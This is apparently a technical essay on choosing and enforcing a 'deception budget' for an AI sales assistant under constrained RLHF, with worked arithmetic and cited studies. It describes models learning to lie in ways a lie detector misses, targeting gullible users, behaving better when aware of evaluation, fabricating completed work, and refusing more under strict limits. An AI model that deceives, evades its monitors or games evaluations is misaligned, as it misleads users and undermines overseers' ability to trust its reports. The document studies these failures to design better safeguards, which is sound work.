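A language model gives at least a small probability to almost any text, so training cannot guarantee that it will never deceive. An imperfect cost model also flags some honest answers, so the measured deception rate is above zero even for a model that never lies. These facts limit what a developer can promise, but they do not make the remaining lies acceptable, and someone can accept them and still favour a permitted rate of zero.

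Disputed cases are a better argument for a budget above zero. A user may ask the sales assistant to play a dishonest shopkeeper in a story, or to write a kind note about a disappointing gift. The text will contain claims that the model represents as false, but few people would call the assistant deceptive. Labellers will disagree about borderline cases. In *Safe RLHF*, where the labels concerned harm, the researchers checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They considered full agreement neither realistic nor affordable. If labels for dishonesty were equally uncertain, the disagreement could be several times a 2% budget.

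It is better to handle disputed cases by excluding requested fiction from the definition of deception and giving labellers an "unclear" option than by raising the budget, because the model can use a larger budget for plain lies. The budget is then left for answers that everyone would call deceptive.

A strict limit could also make the model evasive. An answer that claims nothing cannot be false, so the assistant could meet any deception budget by saying that sound quality is a matter of taste and that customers should check the box. Whether this counts as a violation depends on the definition. In DeceptionBench, Ji and colleagues include "honesty evasion", the avoidance of truthful answers under pressure, as one of five kinds of deception. Under the definition used here, an evasive answer is deceptive only if the model wrote it to create a false belief, so evasion usually would not count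 against the budget.

No one seems to have published an experiment that tightens a limit on dishonesty and counts the resulting evasive answers. The nearest evidence comes from limits on harm, where a refusal counts as safe. Dai and colleagues found that large fixed weights on harmlessness, of 5 or more, improved it but reduced helpfulness.

Ji and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect can be. They tested two small reasoning models before and after safety fine-tuning with a method called STAR-1. A GPT-4o judge compared each model's answers with those of the self-monitoring model, on questions from a harm dataset:

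| Measure | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on helpfulness | 32.3% → 3.0% | 19.6% → 2.2% |
| Wins on harmlessness | 18.2% → 49.5% | 6.5% → 42.4% |
| Deception rate on DeceptionBench | 22.2% → 22.2% | 24.6% → 20.7% |

*Results from Ji and colleagues, before and after STAR-1 fine-tuning.*

The models became much less harmful but almost never won on helpfulness, probably because they refused more often, although the table doesn't show the losing answers. A strict limit on one behaviour can therefore make a model much less useful. Deception rates changed little or not at all, so a limit on harm can't replace a limit on deception.

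In the closest example that involves honesty, Bottman and Oblomkov's code models tended to call correct programs buggy when the reward for that verdict was too high. The comparison is loose because those models responded to a reward, not to a constraint.

Evasiveness is a plausible risk that a designer should measure, but it is a weaker reason to permit deception. A larger deception budget lets the model lie more and gives it no reason to be more forthcoming. Rewarding clear answers, or setting a separate limit on evasive ones, addresses the problem more directly.

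### Why training to exactly zero is difficult

The theory behind dual ascent usually assumes that some model can stay strictly below the limit, a condition called Slater's condition or strict feasibility. Chittepu and colleagues assume it when they prove that a designer can solve the constrained problem by finding the right multiplier. For a deception budget of 2%, the condition holds if some available model deceives less than 2% of the time. A model that declines every question would meet this condition, so strict feasibility doesn't guarantee that a useful model can stay within the budget.

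A budget of zero fails the condition, because each answer has a cost of 0 or 1 and so no model can average below zero. *Safe RLHF* used a threshold of 0 in its first round without this problem, because harm scores can be negative and a cautious model can average well below zero.

The measured deception rate can then never fall below the budget, so dual ascent in CoT Monitor+ can raise the multiplier or leave it unchanged but cannot lower it. Ji and colleagues say that adjusting the multiplier keeps training from over-optimising a single objective. With their constraint, the adjustment can increase the weight on the deception penalty when it is too low but cannot reduce it when it is too high.

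The two-answer example shows where the multiplier ends up. For each λ, take the model that makes the Lagrangian as large as possible and call the resulting value D(λ). If the honest answer earns zero reward, Chittepu and colleagues' general formula becomes:

D(λ) = β · ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ · exp((g − λ)/β)) + λε

Dual ascent looks for the λ that minimizes D. With the earlier inputs (p₀ = 0.2, g = 1, β = 0.1) and a budget of 2%, the minimum is at λ ≈ 1.25. With a budget of zero, the last term disappears and D keeps falling as λ rises, approaching −0.022, the value of an always-honest model after subtracting the KL penalty. The method therefore approaches the right model, but no finite λ produces it. Chittepu and colleagues note this possibility in general and search for λ only up to a fixed maximum.

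Progress also becomes very slow as the deception rate falls. Suppose each update raises λ by 0.1 times the deception rate, and the model adjusts fully before the next update. Going from a 2% rate to 0.2% then takes about 450 updates, and going from 0.2% to 0.02% takes about 4,500 more. These figures are again calculated from the example, not measured. λ would grow faster if the cost model also flagged honest answers as deceptive, but the extra growth would come from those errors rather than from deception.

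A designer can cap the multiplier, but then the cap determines the result. With a budget of zero and a cap of 1.5, the example's multiplier climbs to 1.5 and stays there, leaving a deception rate of 0.17%. This amounts to using a fixed penalty weight of 1.5, except that the multiplier takes time to reach that value.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the model cannot satisfy the constraint. With a budget of zero, the multiplier keeps growing whether the model is stuck at a 5% deception rate or has improved to 0.01%, so the designer has to check the measured rate.

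A small positive threshold is easier to train with than zero, and a developer who believes that no deception is acceptable can still use one. They can keep zero as the rule, investigate each known deceptive answer as a fault, and use a threshold such as 0.1% only to control the Lagrange multiplier. They would then defend 0.1% as the lowest rate they could reliably train the model to reach, not as an acceptable amount of deception.

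### What the allowance is worth

It is possible to calculate how much reward a budget gives up. Let V(ε) be the best value of E[r] − β·KL that a model can achieve with a deception rate of at most ε. When the limit binds, the slope of V is the multiplier, which gives the term "shadow price" its exact meaning:

dV/dε = λ(ε)

In the two-answer example, rearranging the earlier formula for the deception rate gives the price at each budget:

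λ(ε) = g + β · (logit p₀ − logit ε)

At a budget of 2%, the marginal gain in V is 1.25 per unit of budget. One unit is the full range from 0% to 100%, so an extra percentage point adds about 0.0125 to V. The marginal gain rises as the budget shrinks, to 1.55 at 0.1% and 1.78 at 0.01%, and has no upper limit.

Lowering the deception rate from 2% to zero nevertheless sacrifices little. The deceptive answer earns one extra unit of reward, so removing it loses 0.02 units on average. With the KL penalty included, V falls by about 0.027. A model that deceived nearly every time would earn almost 1 extra unit, and a 2% budget already removes 98% of that gain. Task reward alone is therefore a weak reason to stop at 2% instead of going lower. These figures come from the example, and real prompts could offer much larger rewards for a few lies.

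A more complete calculation includes the harm that deception does. Suppose each deceptive answer does harm h, measured in the same units as reward and not already counted in it. The designer then wants to maximise V(ε) − hε. The best budget is the one at which the gain from a little more deception equals the harm:

λ(ε) = h

In the example, h = 1.25 gives a budget of 2%, and h = 1.5 gives 0.17%. If one unit of reward is the $20 profit on a sale, the harm of a deceptive pitch is $25 in the first case and $30 in the second. Increasing the estimated harm by 20% therefore reduces the budget by a factor of about twelve. If h could be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.5, the budget could be anywhere from 8.4% down to 0.17%. Few developers could estimate the harm of a lie precisely enough to choose a budget within that range.

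A more basic problem with using this calculation to defend permitting deception is that it allows answers that do more harm than good. At h = 1.25, each deceptive answer gains 1 and does 1.25 of harm. The formula still permits 2% only because the KL term penalises departures from the starting model's behaviour, including its lies, and the fact that the starting model lies is no reason to want those lies. Without the KL term, the best budget in the example would be zero whenever the harm exceeds the gain.

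Because real prompts vary, some deceptive answers might do more good than harm, but most plausible examples are tact or fiction, which the definition of deception should already exclude. A designer who refuses to trade honesty for reward will reject the calculation from the start.

The equation is more useful in reverse. After training at a 2% budget, the designer can read the final multiplier and check whether the people responsible accept the dollar value of harm it implies for a deceptive pitch. A multiplier of 1.25 means that, at the margin, the budget is too generous if a deceptive pitch does more than $25 of harm. If those people would put the harm at $200, they should lower the budget. This check makes sense only if the multiplier has settled and the reward is in units people can interpret, which is easier for sales than for reward model scores.

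### Deception rates that developers have published

Published rates can show whether a proposed budget is unusually loose or strict, if the measurements are comparable. AEI, an American think tank, summarises figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning found deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. The monitor was right in 81% of the cases it flagged and caught 84% of actual cases. These are probably the most useful published figures for setting a budget, although they are based on the models' reasoning and a deception budget applies to their answers.

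OpenAI compared deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-5.5 did better in some categories and worse in others. Fabricated facts seemed to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. It also found that one model's measured rates differed between its original answers to users and new answers generated from the same kinds of prompts. A test on realistic prompts can therefore misstate the rate in actual use.

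OpenAI separately tested GPT-5.5 as a coding agent. It had the model continue partly completed tasks from internal use with simulated tools, and a monitor rated any misalignment from 0 to 4. The monitor gave a 3 in 0.01% of cases and never gave a 4. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, it gave at least that rating 97.6% of the time, but it did so only 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. The 0.01% figure covers severe misalignment of every kind, and milder faults were more common. In one of these, which comes close to deception, GPT-5.5 acted as if existing work were its own.

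| Figure | What it describes | Measured or permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | Responses from o3 with deceptive reasoning | Measured |
| 2.1% | Responses from GPT-5-thinking with deceptive reasoning | Measured |
| 0.01% | Severe misalignment by GPT-5.5 in simulated coding tasks | Measured |
| Below 50% | Dishonesty under pressure on MASK | Permitted by xAI in 2025 |
| Below 5% | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Permitted by xAI in 2025 |

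*Figures from AEI, OpenAI and xAI. The last row concerns harm and is included for comparison.*

The two limits from xAI are the only figures in the table that a developer chose. The limit on dishonesty is ten times looser than the limit on dangerous questions. Some of that gap is reasonable, since MASK pressures models to lie and its rates should exceed those in everyday use. But a model that lies in almost half of such cases is hardly reliable, and xAI doesn't explain why it chose one in two. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises the same limit in an earlier version and argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A stricter limit would not answer that objection, because it concerns what the benchmark measures.

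xAI (2026) issued a new framework in June. Its passages on loss of control and on accepting risk give no dishonesty rate. They refer instead to acceptance criteria with a "margin of security". A margin is a sensible addition, but without the number outsiders cannot tell whether a model met the limit or whether the company has loosened it.

A published rate may also be low because the model behaves better during tests. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* averages the rate of covert actions over 24 test environments. In 14% of samples, GPT-5 showed awareness that it was being evaluated for alignment. Within individual environments, this awareness had no consistent relationship with deception, but Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaves worse in real use.

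The problem seems to have grown with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo considered its own tests less useful as a result. But Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports about half as many serious misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and much less fabrication of completed work.

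Published rates can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations on 22 September and added results for the new versions, so anyone who cites a rate from the card should specify the test version.

These figures suggest that a 2% budget is loose for ordinary conversation, because GPT-5-thinking was already close to that rate in 2025. They are a much weaker guide for prompts with a strong incentive to lie, where rates on KnownLieBench varied widely between models. The deception rate of the designer's starting model on the designer's own prompts is a better reference point for the sales assistant's budget than these figures.

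### Writing down a number and defending it

The following procedure combines these considerations. It is a recommendation, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Define the count.** State whether the limit applies to answers, claims or conversations, and list the exclusions, such as fiction that the user requested.
2. **Fix the prompts.** Include ordinary requests and requests with an incentive to deceive, and record the share of each. Otherwise, adding easy prompts would lower the rate without changing the model.
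3. **Measure the starting model.** Record its deception rate, its task reward and how often it avoids the question.
4. **Set a ceiling from the consequences.** Convert each candidate rate into a number of deceived people, and decide how many of them the developer could find and compensate.
5. **Find the lowest workable rate.** Train at several budgets below the ceiling and compare their task reward, evasive answers and final multipliers. Rule out rates that the cost model or the number of test prompts cannot support.
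6. **Choose the lowest budget that works.** Leave a margin between the budget and the rate at which the developer would refuse to release the model.
7. **Publish the figure with its reasons.** Name who may change it, and treat any increase as a change of policy that needs its own explanation.

As an invented example, suppose the sales assistant writes 100,000 pitches a month, and the company can trace and refund at most 200 misled customers. If each deceptive pitch misleads one customer, the ceiling is 0.2%. The company trains three models, at 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05%. The first two sell about equally well and answer questions directly, while the third often refuses to describe the product. The company would then choose 0.1%, which allows up to 100 deceptive pitches a month. It could explain each step to a customer or regulator, who could challenge the choice by asking why the company can refund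 only 200 people or whether a different reward would have made the third model less evasive.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may work better than a constraint when a quantity has no clear threshold. If the designer cannot defend any particular figure, saying so is more honest than publishing a budget that looks precise.

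## Deciding which answers share one budget

A limit on the average deception rate does not control where the deceptive answers fall. A sales assistant with a 2% budget could mislead one customer in fifty at random, or it could mislead every customer who asks about one feature and no one else. The designer therefore has to decide which answers to count together, as well as the overall rate. We still assume that the cost model makes no errors.

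### How training spends an average budget

Suppose the two-answer example now has two kinds of prompt. Routine prompts, such as a customer asking about colours, make up 90% of the total, and a deceptive answer to one earns an extra 0.1 reward. The other 10% are high-gain prompts, such as a customer about to buy expensive headphones asking whether they have noise cancelling, and a deceptive answer to one earns an extra 3. The budget allows 5% of all answers to be deceptive, and the other inputs stay the same (p₀ = 0.2, β = 0.1). All figures for this example come from arithmetic, not measurements.

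A single budget has a single multiplier, λ, so a deceptive answer gets the same penalty on every prompt. Training removes deception where the gain from it is well below that penalty and leaves it where the gain is well above. At λ ≈ 2.86, the overall deception rate reaches 5%, but the model deceives on 50% of high-gain prompts and almost never on routine ones.

This way of using the allowance also yields the most reward, an average of 0.15 extra per prompt, compared with 0.02 if the model deceived on 5% of each kind. A stronger KL term spreads the deception somewhat more evenly. With β = 1, the model deceives on 2.3% of routine prompts and 30% of high-gain ones.

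A model can learn to single out such targets even when they are rare. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one task, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users rated encouragement highly, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their urges while behaving appropriately with the rest.

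That task measured manipulation more than deception. In a separate booking task, the model learned to deceive users by telling them that failed bookings had succeeded. Neither task used a cost constraint, so the experiments do not show how a budget would have changed the outcome. But a model that deceived all of those vulnerable users and nobody else would exactly meet a 2% budget.

### Penalising every violation

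*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for cases where very safe answers offset harmful ones. In its example, answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero.

A cost of 0 or 1 rules this out, but deceptive answers can still be distributed unevenly. In the two-group example, which uses such a cost, half the high-gain customers still receive a deceptive answer.

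Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, charges only for violations. It replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so the objective becomes:

maximise E[r − λ·max(C, 0)] − β·KL

A very safe answer now has a cost of zero, the same as a barely safe one, so it cannot offset a harmful one. In each batch, the algorithm trains safe answers on reward alone and unsafe answers on the usual mixture of reward and cost. The penalty weight λ rises with the average violation and never falls, though the researchers cap it. Applying max(·, 0) to the batch average instead of to each answer would let safe answers offset harmful ones again, since an average of −2.5 would incur no penalty.

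They compared RePO with *Safe RLHF* on two small models:

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
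| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

*Results from Peng and colleagues, for harmful content. GPT-4o judged answers to a separate set of prompts.*

A model can meet an average cost limit even when some of its answers are unsafe. The *Safe RLHF* version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost far below the limit of zero, but the cost model scored more than 9% of its answers as unsafe. In another run, the researchers chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the limit on average, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. *Safe RLHF* did not improve safety on those prompts, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

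Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the max(C, 0) term alone, but that claim seems too strong. For Alpaca-7B, they used the *Safe RLHF* model that Dai and colleagues had released instead of training a matched one. For Llama, they trained both versions but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times higher. RePO also reached a lower average cost on both models, so part of its advantage may come from stronger overall pressure to reduce cost. A *Safe RLHF* run with a stricter threshold would have helped separate the two effects.

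When the deception cost is either 0 or 1, max(c, 0) equals c, so RePO's objective amounts to a budget of zero with a penalty that can only rise. RePO could suit a designer who wants no deception at all, but it has no setting for a positive allowance such as a 2% rate, so it does not help distribute one.

### Separate budgets for different kinds of prompt

The most direct way to distribute an allowance is to give each group of prompts its own limit:

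E[c | group k] ≤ ε_k, for every group k

Each group then has its own multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* states the general problem, with a separate threshold for each constrained objective. Its constraints cover different qualities of an answer, but the same structure works for different groups of prompts.

In the two-group example, a 5% limit on each group requires a multiplier of 0.26 for routine prompts and 3.16 for high-gain ones. The overall rate is still 5%, but the model can no longer concentrate its deception on the high-gain customers. The extra reward from deceiving them falls from 0.15 to 0.02 per prompt. A developer who considers that reward illegitimate has little reason to object to the loss.

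Separate budgets also make training harder, because each multiplier has less data. In a batch of 128 answers, about 13 come from a group that makes up 10% of prompts. At a 2% deception rate, fewer than one batch in four would contain a deceptive answer from that group. The designer can sample the group more often or average over more batches. *L3Ms* (2024), which fine-tunes models under limits on both helpfulness and harmlessness, reports that learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, and each added multiplier is another chance to set that rate badly.

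Each group of answers can have its own kind of judge. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a method from Meta that enforces several constraints with a mix of rule-based and language-model judges. For a sales assistant, a rule could compare its claims of having checked stock with the tool log, while a cost model scores its product pitches.

The designer should assign each answer to a group based only on the prompt. If the group depended on the answer, the model could move its deception into the group with the loosest limit. Deception can also be uneven within a group, for example if the assistant deceives only the gullible customers among those asking about refunds. Starting with a few groups based on stakes seems sensible. For example, questions about whether children's headphones cap the volume should have a much lower deception limit than questions about comfort.

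### Limits on each prompt and on the worst tail

A designer could go further and require the deception rate to stay within the budget on every prompt. This would protect customers whom no predefined group covers, but the designer cannot check it directly during training. If the true rate on a prompt were 2%, even a sample of 100 answers would contain no deception about 13% of the time, and training usually samples only a few answers per prompt.

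A limit on the worst tail is a compromise. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. With a 10% tail, CVaR is the average cost of the 10% of answers with the highest costs. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no single tail size is likely to suit every application. Medical advice may call for attention to very rare failures, while the same caution could make casual conversation less helpful. They train one model that takes the tail size as an input, so users can change it without retraining. A developer who publishes a deception budget would need to fix the tail size or disclose who can change it.

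*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tail constraint for harmful content. Its method, RAD, ranks the costs of the trained and starting models' answers, compares the two lists at each rank, and requires a large enough total improvement. Giving weight only to the highest costs turns this into a constraint on CVaR. On Qwen2.5-3B, the CVaR version gave safe answers 97% of the time, versus 93% for *Safe RLHF*. It had a lower tail cost but a higher average cost, and its answers won less often in comparisons scored by a reward model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, it won 28.6% of comparisons with *Safe RLHF* and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The tail constraint therefore made answers to familiar prompts somewhat safer but somewhat less helpful.

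These results depend on costs varying in severity. If each answer costs 0 or 1 and the deception rate is p, the average cost of the worst 10% of answers is p/0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting that average to 0.2 is the same as limiting the deception rate to 2%, so a tail constraint on individual answers adds nothing to a limit on the rate.

A tail limit would be useful if the designer applied it to prompts instead, by limiting the average deception rate on the worst 10% of prompts. In the two-group example, that rate is 50% under a single budget, and a 5% limit would lower it without requiring the designer to identify the high-gain prompts in advance. This is a design suggestion, and measuring that rate during training is a serious problem. Suppose the true rate is 5% on every prompt and training samples two answers to each. By chance, just under 10% of prompts will show at least one deceptive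 answer, so the measured rate on the worst 10% will be 50%, the same as if all the deception were concentrated there. A tail limit on prompts is more practical in testing, where the designer can sample many answers per prompt.

### A learned multiplier for each state

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation in which the model acts. For a language model, it could be the prompt or the conversation so far. A designer can train a neural network to compute a multiplier from the state instead of storing one for every state. The network could learn to output a high multiplier when a customer asks about a missing feature and a low one when a customer asks about colours.

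Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such networks can be less stable than a single multiplier. Any multiplier can lag behind the model's behaviour, but a network adds three problems:

- **Spillover.** Raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states. After lies about noise cancelling, the network might start to penalise honest pitches about sound isolation.
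- **Forgetting.** As the model's behaviour changes, it visits different states. Training the network on those can erase correct penalties for dangerous states that it no longer sees.
- **Distorted steps.** The usual update changes the network's parameters, and the resulting change in the multipliers can differ from the one that dual ascent calls for.

Their remedy first calculates the value that each multiplier should have:

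target λ(x) = max(λ(x) + ρ·F(x), 0)

Here F(x) is the expected future cost from state x, and ρ sets the step size. The network then learns to match these targets by supervised regression. The method also adds a penalty of ρ/2 times the squared violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers take longer to adjust.

The researchers tested this method on eight simulated robot-control tasks, such as reaching a target without hitting obstacles. It had the best overall balance of reward and safety among the methods they compared and fluctuated much less than a standard multiplier network. Replacing the regression step with the usual update made training less stable. At high speeds, the standard network rated almost the whole area as dangerous, while the new one still distinguished obstacles from open space.

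Nobody seems to have tried this on dishonesty, and the theory assumes convexity, which language-model training does not satisfy. Forgetting may matter less for single answers, because the prompts come from a fixed set whatever the model does. It could become a problem again in long conversations, where the model's earlier replies affect what the customer says next. For now, a few separate budgets look safer, because a designer can inspect each multiplier and see what it covers.

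### Weighting deceptive answers by harm

A designer may object that all these limits treat a lie about colour the same as a lie about hearing safety. The designer can instead multiply each deceptive answer's cost c by a weight w that reflects its harm, and limit E[w·c]. The penalty for a deceptive answer then becomes λw, which increases with harm.

The limit no longer refers to a share of answers, however. In the two-group example, suppose that deception on routine prompts has a weight of 1 and the weighted limit stays at 0.05:

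| Weight on high-gain deception | Rate on routine prompts | Rate on high-gain prompts | Share of all answers that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 40 | 5.6% | Almost 0% | 5% |

*Illustrative arithmetic from the two-group example.*

The weights determine who gets deceived, and a designer might not expect how much a change in them matters. When high-gain lies have a weight of 10, the deception rates on routine and high-gain prompts are equal. At a weight of 15, nearly all the deception is on routine prompts, with a rate of about 5.5% there and 0.03% on high-gain ones. The multiplier has to stay near 0.25 to limit routine deception, so a weight of 15 makes the penalty for a high-gain lie about 3.7, which is more than the gain of 3. The weights also set how many routine lies the budget allows in place of one high-gain lie, which is ten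 at a weight of 10.

Separate limits show more openly than weights that some lies are treated as worse than others. Limits of 2% deceptive answers about comfort and 0.1% about hearing safety are easier to check and dispute than a single weighted score. Weights are more useful within a group, where they can steer training away from the worst lies while the budget remains a count of deceptive answers.

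### How the mix of prompts changes the budget

The average in a constraint is an average over the training prompts, so changing the mix changes what the limit allows. In the two-group example, suppose that 10% of real customers send high-gain prompts but the training set contains a different share. The threshold is 5% in every case:

| High-gain share of training prompts | Rate on high-gain prompts | Rate on routine prompts | Overall rate in real use |
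|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost 100% | 3.1% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 50% | Almost 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | Almost 0% | 1% |

*Illustrative arithmetic from the two-group example.*

The same threshold produces real deception rates that differ by a factor of more than twelve, depending on the mix of training prompts. If few prompts give the model a strong incentive to deceive, deceiving on all of them uses only part of the budget, and the model uses the rest to deceive on routine prompts. Adding many strong-incentive prompts makes the limit stricter.

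In Peng and colleagues' experiments on harm, whether the model exceeded the limit at the start also depended on the prompts. They kept the starting model and threshold the same and chose three sets of prompts on which the average cost began above, near and below the limit. *Safe RLHF* kept its threshold at −3 from the second round to the third while adding prompts that had elicited harmful answers, so the same threshold may have been stricter for the new mix.

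If the training mix is known to differ from real use, a designer can correct the average by weighting each group's answers by that group's share of real use. Separate budgets make this correction unnecessary between groups, because adding routine prompts no longer loosens the limit on high-gain ones. The mix within each group still matters, so the designer should record it and recheck the limits whenever the training set changes.

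## Adjusting the threshold for cost-model error

So far, the training threshold has equalled the deception budget, which assumes that the cost model makes no errors. A real cost model misses some deceptive answers and flags some honest ones, so the share of answers it flags differs from the share that are deceptive. A designer who knows both error rates can correct the threshold with simple algebra. The correction is valid only while the error rates stay the same, and training tends to change them.

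### From flagged answers to deceptive ones

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive answers that the cost model flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest answers that it flags. If a share p of all answers are deceptive, the flagged answers consist of p·TPR deceptive ones and (1 − p)·FPR honest ones. Setting p equal to the budget ε gives the threshold:

d = ε·TPR + (1 − ε)·FPR

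Solving for ε gives the true deception rate that a threshold permits:

ε = (d − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the cost model catches 90% of the sales assistant's deceptive pitches and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The threshold for a 2% budget is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%. At that threshold, the cost model flags 67 of every 1,000 pitches, of which 18 are deceptive and 49 are honest. Nearly three quarters of the penalties fall on honest pitches because honest pitches are much more common.

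If a designer skipped the correction and set the threshold at 2%, the assistant could not meet it just by being honest, because the cost model would flag 5% of pitches even if the assistant never lied. The measured cost would exceed the threshold by at least 3 percentage points at every update, so dual ascent would keep raising λ throughout training. Each wrongly flagged honest pitch loses λ, so the penalty for these pitches would also grow without limit. The assistant could meet the threshold only by changing which honest pitches it writes, for example by replacing specific claims about the product with vague ones. The same problem occurs at any threshold below the FPR.

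Even the corrected threshold sits close to that floor. The gap is 1.7 percentage points for a 2% budget and less than 0.1 points for a 0.1% budget, so a small error in the estimated FPR can greatly change how much deception the threshold permits. At a threshold of 6.7%, a true FPR of 4% would permit 3.1% deception, while a true FPR of 6% would permit only 0.8%. A very small budget makes sense only if the cost model's FPR is roughly as small as the budget, and sampling error in the estimates makes this harder still.

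Errors also change the meaning of the multiplier. If the cost model's mistakes are random, a deceptive answer loses λ·TPR on average and an honest one loses λ·FPR. The difference is λ(TPR − FPR), or 0.85λ here. In the two-answer example, λ must reach about 1.47 to produce a 2% deception rate, compared with 1.25 for a perfect cost model. The implied harm of a lie is therefore the final multiplier times TPR − FPR, not the multiplier itself.

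### How training changes the error rates

The TPR and FPR are averages over the answers that the model happens to write. Training penalises the lies that the cost model catches and leaves the others alone, so the remaining lies are increasingly ones that it misses, and the TPR falls. Honest answers also shift towards wording that avoids flags, which lowers the FPR. With the threshold still at 6.7%, the permitted deception rate changes as follows:

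| TPR | FPR | True deception rate permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 11.6% |

*Illustrative arithmetic from the formula above.*

The training log records 6.7% of answers as flagged in every row, so the constraint looks satisfied. It may be surprising that the lower FPR in the third row allows more lies. The threshold included an allowance for false alarms, and once those stop, the model can lie more often without exceeding the threshold.

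A small change to the two-answer example shows how badly the adjusted threshold can fail. The figures are again calculated, not measured. The deceptive answer now comes in two kinds, one that the cost model always catches and one that it always misses. The starting model gives the first kind 18% of the time and the second 2%, so the TPR starts at 0.9. The honest answer is split in the same way, with 5% of honest answers flagged. If g = 1, β = 0.1 and the threshold is 6.7%, the best model for the constrained problem deceives in 99.8% of its answers, mostly with lies that the cost model misses. Raising λ does not help, because those lies never incur the penalty. With β = 1, the KL term keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour and the deception rate is 12.4%, still six times the budget.

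Real models cannot sort their lies this neatly. One large experiment has tested how well they learn to do it.

### Training with a lie detector in the loop

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies dishonesty rather than harm. It introduces DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. In each, the system prompt lists some facts, a user asks about one of them, and the dataset supplies a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. A reply counts as deceptive only if the earlier context directly contradicts it, which mostly excludes false replies given out of ignorance.

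The researchers used 5% of the data to train a lie detector, a simple classifier applied to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then generated preferences for the rest by giving 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful reply and −1 to a detected lie, which imitates a labeller who likes the deceptive reply unless someone points out the deception. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the simulated labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time. The best strategy was therefore to lie in ways the detector would miss.

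Whether the trained models found that strategy depended on three things.

With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model by comparing several of its answers to each prompt, the rate of lying changed abruptly with the detector's true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies it caught. Models lied in fewer than 25% of answers when the detector caught more than 80% of lies, and in more than 85% of answers when it caught 60–70%. When Cundy and Gleave tested the deceptive models at the detector setting they had used for labelling, the detector missed nearly all of the lies.

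At a true positive rate (TPR) of about 68%, raising the KL coefficient from 0 to 0.5 reduced the deception rate from as much as 95% to about 25%. At a TPR of about 91%, raising the coefficient made much less difference. The KL term protects against deception only if the starting model is already mostly honest. When the term was very weak, answers became repetitive and formulaic.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, so the model doesn't explore by generating new answers and having them scored. For realistic TPRs, DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers. This is a point in favour of the constrained version of DPO by Liu, Zheng and Sun, even though its reliance on fixed answers seemed like a drawback earlier.

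The result for TPR seems to come from a shortage of examples. If the detector catches nearly every lie, the training data contain too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they have in common. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model on the exact points instead of the preferences, which made it easier to learn from few examples. Models trained with the second reward model became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one.

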